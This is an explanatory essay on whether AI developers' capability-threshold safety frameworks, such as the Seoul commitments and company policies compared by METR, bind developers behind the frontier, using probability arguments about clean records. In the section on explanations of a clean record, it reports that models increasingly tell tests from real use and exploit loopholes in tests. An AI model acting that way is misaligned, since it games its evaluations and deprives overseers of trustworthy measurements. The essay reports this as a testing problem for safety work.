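# Do capability-threshold commitments bind AI developers far behind the frontier?

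## What a capability-threshold commitment is and who has made one

A capability-threshold commitment is an AI developer's promise to take specified precautions once one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack, or automating AI research. The precautions range from tighter security to halting the model's release or training. Developers publish these promises in a document usually called a safety framework, although each company has its own title. Most of the promises began as voluntary, and some laws now require large developers to publish such a document.

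### The if-then form

The typical promise is conditional, as in OpenAI's rule on biological weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas the company tracks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the exact thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a "novice", anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. This help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At a higher level, "Critical", a model could,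 for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release.

The case for the conditional form is mostly about timing, because nobody knows in advance which model will be the first to give a novice that kind of help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, argues in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a concrete trigger lets developers avoid paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late. On the Forum's account, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer judges whether the added safeguards leave the risk low enough to deploy the model or continue training it, so crossing the threshold does not by itself stop a release.

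Companies have already acted on such commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several developers that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. These developers acted on weaker evidence than proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

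Such a framework has up to five parts. The scope defines which models it covers. The screen, if there is one, is a light preliminary check that determines whether a covered model gets full dangerous-capability testing. The threshold is the stated level of dangerous capability. The response is what the developer has promised to do at that level, such as protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards) or holding back a release. Reporting is what the developer tells the public or a government about the other parts. A model that falls outside the scope, or that passes the screen as harmless, may never get the tests that would show whether it had reached a threshold.

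### From three company policies to twenty signatories

METR introduced the idea of capability-threshold commitments in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares these three detailed policies.

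At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen organisations promised to adopt a practice that had until then been limited to three companies. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that the sixteen had agreed to a common text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The Paris summit was days away, so they had almost no time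 to meet the original deadline, if it applied to them at all.

The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Five of them concern the management of risk. Signatories promise to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I);
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them (II);
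- explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights (III);
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it (IV);
- keep investing in their ability to do all of this (V).

The document's strongest commitment is in paragraph IV, where signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

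The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, on internal governance (VI). Signatories will assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the earlier promises. The last two paragraphs deal with transparency. Signatories will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They will also explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking them (VIII).

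The commitments include both triggered and standing duties. A triggered duty, such as the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy, applies only once a model reaches a threshold. Most of the other paragraphs consist of duties to assess, set thresholds, assign staff and publish. These are standing duties, which apply whether or not any model reaches a threshold.

Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and may change its approach later if it explains the change in public. It may define the thresholds by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, rather than by capability. The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which matters a great deal for a company some way behind. The text provides no penalty for breaking the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety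 Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What the published frameworks contain

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework that METR counted. METR recorded which of nine common elements each framework contained. In the table, "elicitation" means testers' use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out everything a model can do.

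| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation during testing | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
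| Timing and frequency of testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Three of the twelve frameworks contain no capability threshold, so their requirements do not depend on a model reaching a stated level of dangerous ability. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, focuses on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Nvidia, the chip maker, sorts its models by a mixture of capability, intended use and autonomy. But companies further behind the frontier do not always have less complete frameworks. The six frameworks that contain all nine elements include those of Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, as well as those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

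METR counts whether a framework contains an element, not whether that element binds the developer. Amazon's framework makes a plain conditional commitment: when tests show that a frontier model has crossed a threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier models. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR credited xAI with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. A few months later, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, found no procedure connecting a breached xAI threshold to a decision about deployment, and called the thresholds effectively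 non-binding. The two assessments may rest on different versions of the framework, but they also apply different tests, and the Institute's test is the one that matters for what a company will do.

Several of the frameworks that include biological thresholds set them at roughly the same level. Anthropic's threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42's concerns a person with only introductory experience of biology, and Magic's concerns a non-expert who could synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. Microsoft's "High" level includes meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education in making a known weapon. These definitions differ in ways that would matter in a borderline case, but they are similar even though the companies' models differ in capability.

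Some of the frameworks in the count have since changed. METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was assessing version 3.0. On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework's added section on loss of control and promises regular reports on the company's test results and the reasons for its deployment decisions. The Institute also credits Google DeepMind and xAI with updates, although the additions it describes for Google DeepMind, on manipulation and misalignment, were largely in the version METR had already counted.

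OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model called Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattack capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No replacement appears among the safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

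These revisions affect the table's rows about halting. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach a red line, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four companies' frameworks are among the eight with conditions for halting development, but the table is dated December 2025, and some of those conditions may be weaker now.

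### The signatories behind the leaders

A lagging developer is one whose best model is clearly less capable than the leading models of the same date. Among the Seoul signatories, observers usually place ten in this group:

- Mistral, the best-known French AI company;
- Cohere;
- Amazon and Microsoft, for the models they build themselves;
- IBM;
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both in Abu Dhabi;
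- Naver and Samsung, both South Korean;
- Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed at Seoul as Zhipu.

The label describes only a firm's measured capability, not its size or how careful it is, and a single release can make it out of date. The ten firms are at very different distances from the frontier and have promised different things. Microsoft has a framework with every element on METR's list, while Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework as of mid-2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two prominent Chinese developers, never signed, so no one can hold them to those commitments.

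A company in this group can keep an if-then commitment without changing a single decision. If its best model is nowhere near being able to help a novice make a weapon, for example, the company has already kept its promise to hold back a model that could. Its record therefore doesn't show whether it would stop a profitable release or ignore its own framework once following it hurt its business. Do capability-threshold commitments constrain lagging developers at all, and if so, through which of their parts? What could an outsider look at, before any threshold is reached, to tell whether such a company would keep its word?

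## Why a clean record means little when no threshold was reached

A company whose models have never come close to a threshold can truthfully claim to have kept its promise to hold back dangerous ones. As evidence of how it would treat a more dangerous model, that claim is worth almost nothing, for the following reasons:

1. A triggered duty applies only once a model reaches the threshold.
2. None of the company's models has reached it.
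3. The company has therefore had no opportunity to breach the duty.
4. A company that would keep the duty and a company that would break it would have the same record so far.
5. An outsider therefore cannot use the absence of breaches to tell which kind of company this is.

When no threshold was reached, we cannot tell from a company's clean record whether it is reliable, so this argument does not accuse the company of being unreliable.

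The premises are open to some doubt. They leave out standing duties, which a company can neglect however weak its models are. When a triggered duty starts also depends on how the company words it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop these commitments, makes the main case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He describes a "buffer", under which the duty starts when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer starts the duty earlier, but not early enough to matter to a company several years behind.

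Usually the company itself determines that no model has reached the threshold, and the wording of thresholds leaves room for judgement. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the main criticisms of company frameworks, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's original framework. A company might decide that its model falls short of a threshold when another tester would decide that the model has reached it. If the company is wrong and releases the model, it has broken its promise and may not know it. This matters less the further a model is from the threshold, provided that somebody has measured the distance.

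### Vacuous truth and slack

Logicians call a conditional statement vacuously true when its "if" part is false. For example, a zoo with no tigers can truthfully say that it has vaccinated all of its tigers and also that it has vaccinated none of them, so neither statement shows how well it looks after animals. Similarly, a developer without a dangerous model has kept the promise to hold back every dangerous model, but it would also have kept a promise to release every dangerous model the day it was finished, so its record is equally consistent with both policies.

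Engineers ran into this problem with software that checks chip and program designs by searching for any possible run that violates a stated requirement. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, a paper on these tools, gives the example of a requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request. A design that never generates a request meets this requirement. When a design fails, the software produces a counterexample, but when a design passes, most tools give no further information, and the engineer may not notice that something still needs fixing. Researchers therefore developed a further check to detect such vacuous passes.

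Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. The paper defines a narrower type, in which, roughly, the "if" part of the requirement never comes true, and reports that in the researchers' experience this type always pointed to a mistake in the design, its assumed surroundings or the requirement. That finding doesn't carry over to AI. A chip designer expects requests to occur, so their complete absence is suspicious. Hardly anyone wants an AI model to become capable of helping with a biological weapon, and if none does, nothing is wrong with the promise. Even so, such a pass shouldn't be taken to show that the company would act.

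Economists call a limit non-binding when relaxing it would not change what anyone does. If a bakery may buy at most 100 kilograms of flour a day but its only oven is full after 60, the limit has 40 kilograms of slack. Raising or abolishing the limit would not lead the bakery to bake more bread, so its shadow price is zero. In a safety framework, slack is the distance between a model's capability and the threshold that would trigger a duty. A company with plenty of slack could delete the threshold and go on releasing the same models. But if the bakery buys a second oven, or the company buys enough chips, the slack may run out and the limit may start to bind.

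A company can also stay below a threshold on purpose, for instance by leaving virology papers out of its training data. The threshold then affects what the company does, even though no duty ever comes into force. A less scrupulous company would have behaved differently, so this is an exception to the claim that both kinds of company would have the same record. But deliberate restraint seldom explains why a lagging developer is behind. Such a developer's models usually trail in mathematics and general knowledge as well as biology, which a promise about weapons would not explain.

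### What each kept promise is worth

Some arithmetic shows how quickly evidence builds up once a company reaches thresholds. All probabilities in the AI examples below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates about any real company.

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that a company is as likely to be reliable as not. A reliable company, let us say, keeps a triggered duty with probability 0.95, and an unreliable one keeps it with probability 0.6. (Even an unreliable company will often do what it promised, because sometimes that costs little.) A trigger event is an occasion on which a model reaches a threshold, so that the duty applies. After n trigger events, all of them followed by the promised response, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the company is reliable:

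0.5 × 0.95^n / (0.5 × 0.95^n + 0.5 × 0.6^n)

With no trigger events, both powers equal 1 and the outsider's probability stays at 0.5. One kept promise raises it to 0.61, and five raise it to 0.91. A broken promise would have more effect than a kept one, since a breach at the first trigger event would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.11. A company that never reaches a threshold has no opportunity to gain or lose trust in this way.

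A second calculation requires no starting opinion about the company. It comes from medicine, where doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has yet had. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. If the true risk of a bad outcome is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean series is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the "rule of three", and Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The paper applied the rule to published series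 in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

If trigger events take the place of operations and breaches the place of injuries, the two calculations give these results:

| Trigger events, all kept | Probability that the company is reliable | Highest breach rate compatible with the record (95% limit) |
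|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% (no information) |
| 1 | 0.61 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 30 | above 0.99 | about 10% |

The formula would divide by zero in the first row, but the reasoning behind it still holds. A company with no trigger events will have no breaches whatever its underlying breach rate, so its record doesn't rule out any rate.

The two columns rest on different assumptions, which is why a company with five kept promises looks very likely to be reliable in one but might break its word almost half the time in the other. The first calculation allows only two kinds of company, with breach rates of 5% and 40%, while the second allows any rate. Surgeons can collect hundreds of cases, but even a leading AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so the limit in the last column will stay high for a long time, for leaders as well as laggards.

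Ranking companies by that column would be a mistake. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series produces a high limit because it contains little information, and its true risk may be no greater than that of a large one. A lagging developer with a limit of 100% may well be more trustworthy than a leading one with a limit of 45%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds a practical objection to using the rule of three for comparisons. The rule is no longer simple once one of the cases has a bad outcome, so people tend to mix methods and produce inconsistent assessments.

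With few trigger events or none, the answer depends heavily on what the outsider believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how large this effect can be. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, about twelve times the old agent's risk. But an analyst who starts by assuming that the two agents are probably similar, and then takes account of the 167 patients, gets an upper limit of 0.11%. Even starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral can give very different results. After ten patients without a reaction, their upper limits range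 from nearly zero to 24%.

When there are no cases, an estimate rests entirely on the prior belief. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid about this and building the prior from everything one knows. In their example, the analyst had long experience with a similar contrast agent. For a lagging developer, the nearest equivalents would be its record on its standing duties and the records of other companies that have reached thresholds. Both are weaker guides than experience with a similar drug, because companies differ in their owners, their finances and the pressure they are under. Still, an outsider who wants a better estimate than 0.50 has to use evidence other than the record on triggered duties.

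Both calculations assume that trigger events are independent and that a company's reliability stays constant, but either assumption could be wrong. The same executives, under pressure from the same investors, might face five trigger events in one year. If all five outcomes had to be the same, they would count as only one observation, and the probability that the company is reliable would be 0.61 instead of 0.91. Reliability can also change when a company gets a new chief executive, runs short of money or rewrites its framework.

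A kept promise is also weaker evidence of reliability when it was easy to keep. If the safeguards are cheap and no competitor is close, even an unreliable company might do what it promised nine times out of ten. Five kept promises of that sort would raise the probability that the company is reliable only from 0.50 to 0.57. Scholars of international treaties have long argued over how to interpret such easy compliance. For an AI company, keeping a promise that delayed a profitable release would be far stronger evidence.

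### Breaches that stay hidden

So far the calculations have assumed that outsiders hear about every trigger event and every breach. In practice a company's public record suffers only if it reaches a threshold, breaks its promise and somebody finds out. Call the probability of reaching a threshold in a given period t, the probability of a breach if that happens b, and the probability that a breach becomes publicly known r. The chance of a clean public record is then:

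1 − t·b·r

Suppose two companies each have a 40% chance of breaking their commitment if they reach a threshold (b = 0.4). The laggard has a 5% chance of reaching one, and a breach would become known 30% of the time, assuming fewer journalists and outside testers examine its models. For the leader, the figures are 90% and 70%. The laggard then has a 99.4% chance of a clean public record, and the leader has a 74.8% chance. Someone who knew only their public records would probably think better of the laggard, although both are equally likely to break their commitment once they reach a threshold.

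Most of this difference comes from t. If the laggard received as much scrutiny as the leader, its chance of looking clean would fall only from 99.4% to 98.6%. If it kept its own level of scrutiny but reached thresholds as often as the leader, the chance would fall to 89.2%. Extra scrutiny has little effect because journalists and testers can't discover a breach unless the company has had occasion to commit one.

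Combining the formula with Bayes's rule shows how much a clean public record should change an outsider's estimate that a company is reliable. Suppose again that a reliable company breaches 5% of the time and an unreliable one 40%, and that the outsider initially puts the probability of reliability at 0.50. A clean public record raises that probability to 0.501 for the laggard and 0.56 for the leader. One confirmed case of a company reaching a threshold and keeping its promise raises it further, to 0.61, because a leader with a clean public record may have had no trigger event or may have hidden a breach. Public confirmation that a company kept its promise is therefore better evidence than the absence of bad news, for leaders as well as laggards.

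The formula is crude. A company under financial strain may be more likely both to rush towards a threshold and to break its promise there, which would link t and b. The value of r is also less obvious for laggards than the example suggests. Several publish their models' weights, so anyone with the skill and computers can test those models after release. This makes a dangerous capability easier to discover, but by then the company cannot take the weights back.

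### Four explanations of a clean record

A company may have no reported breach because its models are well below the thresholds, because it hasn't tested them, because it hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell, or because it reached a threshold and complied. More than one of these can apply to the same company. For example, its tests may show that its models are well below the cyberattack threshold, while it has never tested their biological capabilities.

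Slack is the innocent explanation for a clean record, and usually the most likely one for a company far behind the frontier. The evidence for it is often indirect, however, because observers tend to rank a model by its general benchmark scores. A model's abilities are uneven, and Bengio and colleagues describe even the leading systems as "jagged", excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A modest general model trained on a lot of biology data might be better at biology than its overall rank suggests. Weaker general ability makes a dangerous capability less likely, but measuring the slack in a particular field requires a test in that field.

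A company that has not tested its model properly may have reached a threshold without knowing it. Testing is hard even for companies that try. Karnofsky explains that a model that appears to lack a capability may show it when prompted differently, trained further or given more tools, so testers must try hard to get its best performance. Bengio and colleagues add that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A lagging developer with a small safety team might well test less reliably than the leaders, although its weaker models may also be less able to tell when they are being tested.

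When disclosure is missing, the company knows something that the public does not. It may have found that its model reached a threshold and released it without the promised safeguards. Or it may have found nothing alarming but published too little for anyone else to check. Pistillo cites critics who doubt that outsiders can verify the frameworks at all, partly because the thresholds are so loosely worded. He also cites the British government's advice that companies define thresholds by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. If a threshold is less specific than that, even publishing the full test results may not settle whether the model reached it.

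Compliance in the full sense means that a model reached the threshold and the company did what it had promised. Of the four explanations, only this one provides direct evidence of how the company behaves once a duty is triggered. Some leading developers can point to cases like this, or close to it, but a company whose models have always been well below the threshold cannot, even if it would have kept its promises.

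Readers can use published documents to tell some of these explanations apart. Thorough tests with results far below the threshold would establish slack. A result at or near the threshold, with a description of the safeguards that followed, would be evidence of compliance. If a company publishes nothing, all four explanations remain possible.

### The case for promises that cost little until danger appears

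Supporters of capability thresholds have a good answer to much of this, which is that the design is working as intended when a duty isn't triggered. Karnofsky makes the fullest case for that design. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky's central example is a commitment about weapons of mass destruction. The developer picks a "tripwire capability", such as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky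 argues that such a commitment, if well designed and followed, would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability".

He has good reasons for wanting to exempt weaker models from safeguards, which are expensive and difficult. When he wrote, nobody knew how to make a language model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones. The developer must also protect the weights, which may rule out publishing them. Requiring all this for a model that could not help a weapon-maker would heavily burden its developer and users without protecting anyone.

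The conditional form also makes agreement easier, because people do not have to settle their disagreement about the future of AI first. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support a commitment because they expect it to lead to important safeguards soon, while those who think such capabilities are remote or impossible can accept it because they expect it to require little beyond running evaluations.

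An insurer that has sold fire policies in a town where no house has burned down has paid out nothing, and no customer has grounds for complaint, because the policies were supposed to cost the insurer little in a year without fires. Similarly, it would be unfair to accuse a lagging developer of shirking or making an empty promise just because it has never held back a release. If its models are harmless in the relevant respects, it has done everything the conditional part of its promise requires.

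A developer that has not reached a threshold has not yet shown whether it will keep its commitment. The commitment's design explains why there is no record of compliance, but it cannot replace one. Karnofsky, the design's leading advocate, does not offer it as evidence that companies will keep their promises. He treats adherence as a separate question, which includes whether developers run the tests correctly, interpret the results reasonably and put the protections in place. He looks to company boards, outside auditors and eventually regulation for an answer, and he does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

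The defence also depends on testing. Even the sceptics who expect little beyond evaluations do expect evaluations, and without them nobody can know that the threshold hasn't been reached. The tests need not be ruinously expensive for a company with weak models. The most informative one Karnofsky considers practical would have novices attempt laboratory tasks like those in weapons production, but with a harmless substitute. Cheaper tests check how well the model answers questions about chemistry and biology. They are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser. A good score is much less conclusive, because a model that knows the answers may still be unable to guide someone through the work, and the developer would then need a harder test. A company far below the threshold can therefore show that it is at modest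 cost. A company that has run no relevant test has a weaker claim that the design is working, since it hasn't checked whether its models have reached the threshold.

A safety framework can constrain a company's future decisions even when its past record contains no evidence either way, just as a fire policy binds the insurer before anyone makes a claim. The framework may also affect the company before it nears a threshold. Karnofsky argues that commitments help developers plan, and quotes Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time for the models that would need them. But this benefit requires the company to expect to reach the threshold and to start work early. A developer far behind the frontier will not hire anyone because of a threshold that it considers other companies' concern.

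Yet many developers behind the frontier are likely to reach a threshold if they keep improving. Karnofsky expects any given set of capabilities to become cheaper and easier to produce, which allows more companies to produce them. Pistillo gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in the winter of 2024–25 that, by its own account, beat well-known American models on several benchmarks and cost about 5.6 million dollars to train. If thresholds stay where they are, each better model brings a company closer to them, and its commitment may eventually stop it from releasing one. The comparison with insurance is too generous here, because an insurer cannot rewrite the policy once the house is on fire, whereas a developer can revise its framework while its next model is approaching the threshold.

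## How safety frameworks decide whether a model needs full testing

A lagging developer can show how far its models are below the capability thresholds only by testing them, and its own safety framework may not require the tests. A weak model may fall outside the framework's scope, or score too low on the screening test to get full dangerous-capability testing. The developer will then have followed its framework without measuring that distance.

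### Whether a lagging developer has a covered model

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the UK government's text, every reference to a model or system means a frontier one. A company whose best model is a year behind the leaders could therefore say that none of its models are covered, so the commitments don't require it to assess or hold back any of them.

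Signatories also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, but that promise too is limited to frontier models. Read literally, it requires a leading company to track its newest models as they approach a threshold, but doesn't require a company with no frontier model to monitor anything, even though monitoring is most useful while a model is still some way from the threshold.

The companies' actions are better evidence. METR lists Magic, G42 and Microsoft among companies that adopted policies before they had trained and deployed frontier models. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and said the framework reinforced its commitment to the Seoul text. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also traces its origin to Seoul. If these companies had thought the commitments applied only once they had a frontier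 model, they would not have needed to publish a framework by the deadline. But publishing one is easy and good for a company's reputation, so it doesn't prove how they read the text.

The Seoul text is best read as making two kinds of promise. The promises to publish a framework, set thresholds and assign staff apply to every signatory, whether or not it has a frontier model. The promises to assess, monitor and hold back models apply only to frontier models. On this reading, Mistral and Z.ai can't excuse their missing frameworks by saying their models are weak. But a lagging signatory that has published a framework can leave all its models untested without breaking the Seoul text.

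Another problem is that the Seoul definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, while the capability thresholds stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of the leading companies' frameworks, reports that Anthropic provisionally declared its lower biological threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A developer eighteen months behind would have a comparable model in November 2026. That model might give a novice as much help with a weapon as Claude Opus 4 could, but the Seoul definition would exclude it because it would be far behind the most advanced models of its own date. A company that stays that far behind can remain outside the definition indefinitely, however dangerous its models become.

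### The screens in five frameworks

Leading companies use screens too. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully tested. It repeated full testing if the new model was "notably more capable", which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Companies use this kind of screen to decide when to repeat full testing, whereas lagging developers often use screens to decide whether to do it at all.

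Magic uses a fixed score on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, to decide when a model needs full testing. If a model exceeds 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic has promised to halt development until they are, which is an unusually strong promise for a small company. The threshold doesn't depend on how well other companies' models do, so even a company that stays behind the frontier will cross it as coding models improve generally.

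It is unclear whether any Magic model has passed the 50% threshold. Under the policy, engineers must tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model passes the benchmark thresholds, and a member of staff reports the latest scores to the board every quarter, so the board should know. Magic does not appear to have publicly announced that a model passed 50%, or that Magic wrote the tests or halted development as a result.

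Under its framework, G42 first runs preliminary tests on open-source and in-house benchmarks relevant to a particular hazard. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than an outside organisation's model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous capability, G42 tests in depth. G42 developed the framework with METR and with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

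Microsoft has considerably changed how it decides which models need full testing, but both versions of its framework begin with a "leading indicator assessment". This measures six general abilities, such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning and advanced software engineering. Only a model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment of whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. In 2025, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Under that definition, a model behind the frontier would never get the deeper assessment.

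Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) no longer includes that definition, although models must still show frontier capabilities to qualify for the deeper assessment. Microsoft therefore has to decide what the phrase means. The new version is clearer about which models the company must screen. In 2025 it had to screen models that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training). It must now screen models that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York, plus models that it has fine-tuned heavily. Microsoft has given up some of its discretion over which models it screens, but it still has discretion over which ones get the deeper assessment.

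Microsoft applies baseline security protection to every model that undergoes the leading indicator assessment, even if the model doesn't go on to the deeper assessment. It repeats the leading indicator assessment at least every six months. It used to promise to repeat the deeper assessment as often, but now repeats it only after a material change in the deployed model's risks.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, originally made testing depend on a model's class. It sorted AI by technological level into hyper-scale, frontier and future systems and concentrated its evaluations on the frontier class. Naver (2024) planned to evaluate frontier systems, those that "perform at the highest level", every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. For systems in the class below, the evaluation cycle was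 "non-existent". The schedule therefore required no tests of Naver's own models if the company judged that they were not in the frontier class.

Naver has since replaced this framework with a second version, which it describes as "service-centered" and links partly to South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reports that the old framework covered individual models, while the new one covers AI services that may combine several models, and that performance is no longer the only criterion. The three-month and sixfold rule may well have been changed or dropped.

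Amazon has the simplest rule of the five. It promises to run "maximal capability evaluations" on every frontier model it develops, before deployment and again before any update that could meaningfully increase the model's abilities. These evaluations are meant to find the outer limits of what a model can do, and Amazon promises to publish information about them when it launches a model. A low preliminary score can't exempt a model, so whether it needs full testing depends on whether Amazon counts it as frontier. If Amazon means its own frontier and not the industry's, it must fully test each of its leading models, even when they are well behind its rivals' models. Magic's rule can also require full tests of a lagging model, but only after the model has scored above 50%.

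### Cohere and Nvidia, which have no thresholds to screen for

METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's or Nvidia's frameworks, so neither company has to decide whether a model is strong enough to compare with one. At Cohere, the chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe and ready for customers, using the results of final testing and authority delegated by the chief executive. Customers may run further tests. Nvidia interviews its engineers in addition to running formal tests, because they may have noticed early warning signs that a benchmark missed. It says its risk teams have the authority to change development timelines and launch decisions.

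For a weak model, these arrangements could be more demanding than a threshold framework. Cohere's chief scientist has to approve every product, however far it is behind the frontier, whereas a weak Microsoft model may never reach the people who assess weapons risks. But neither Cohere nor Nvidia has named a level of biological or cyberattack ability at which it must act. If Cohere released a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, critics couldn't point to a sentence in the framework that it had violated. Nvidia mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", but the company decides when that is.

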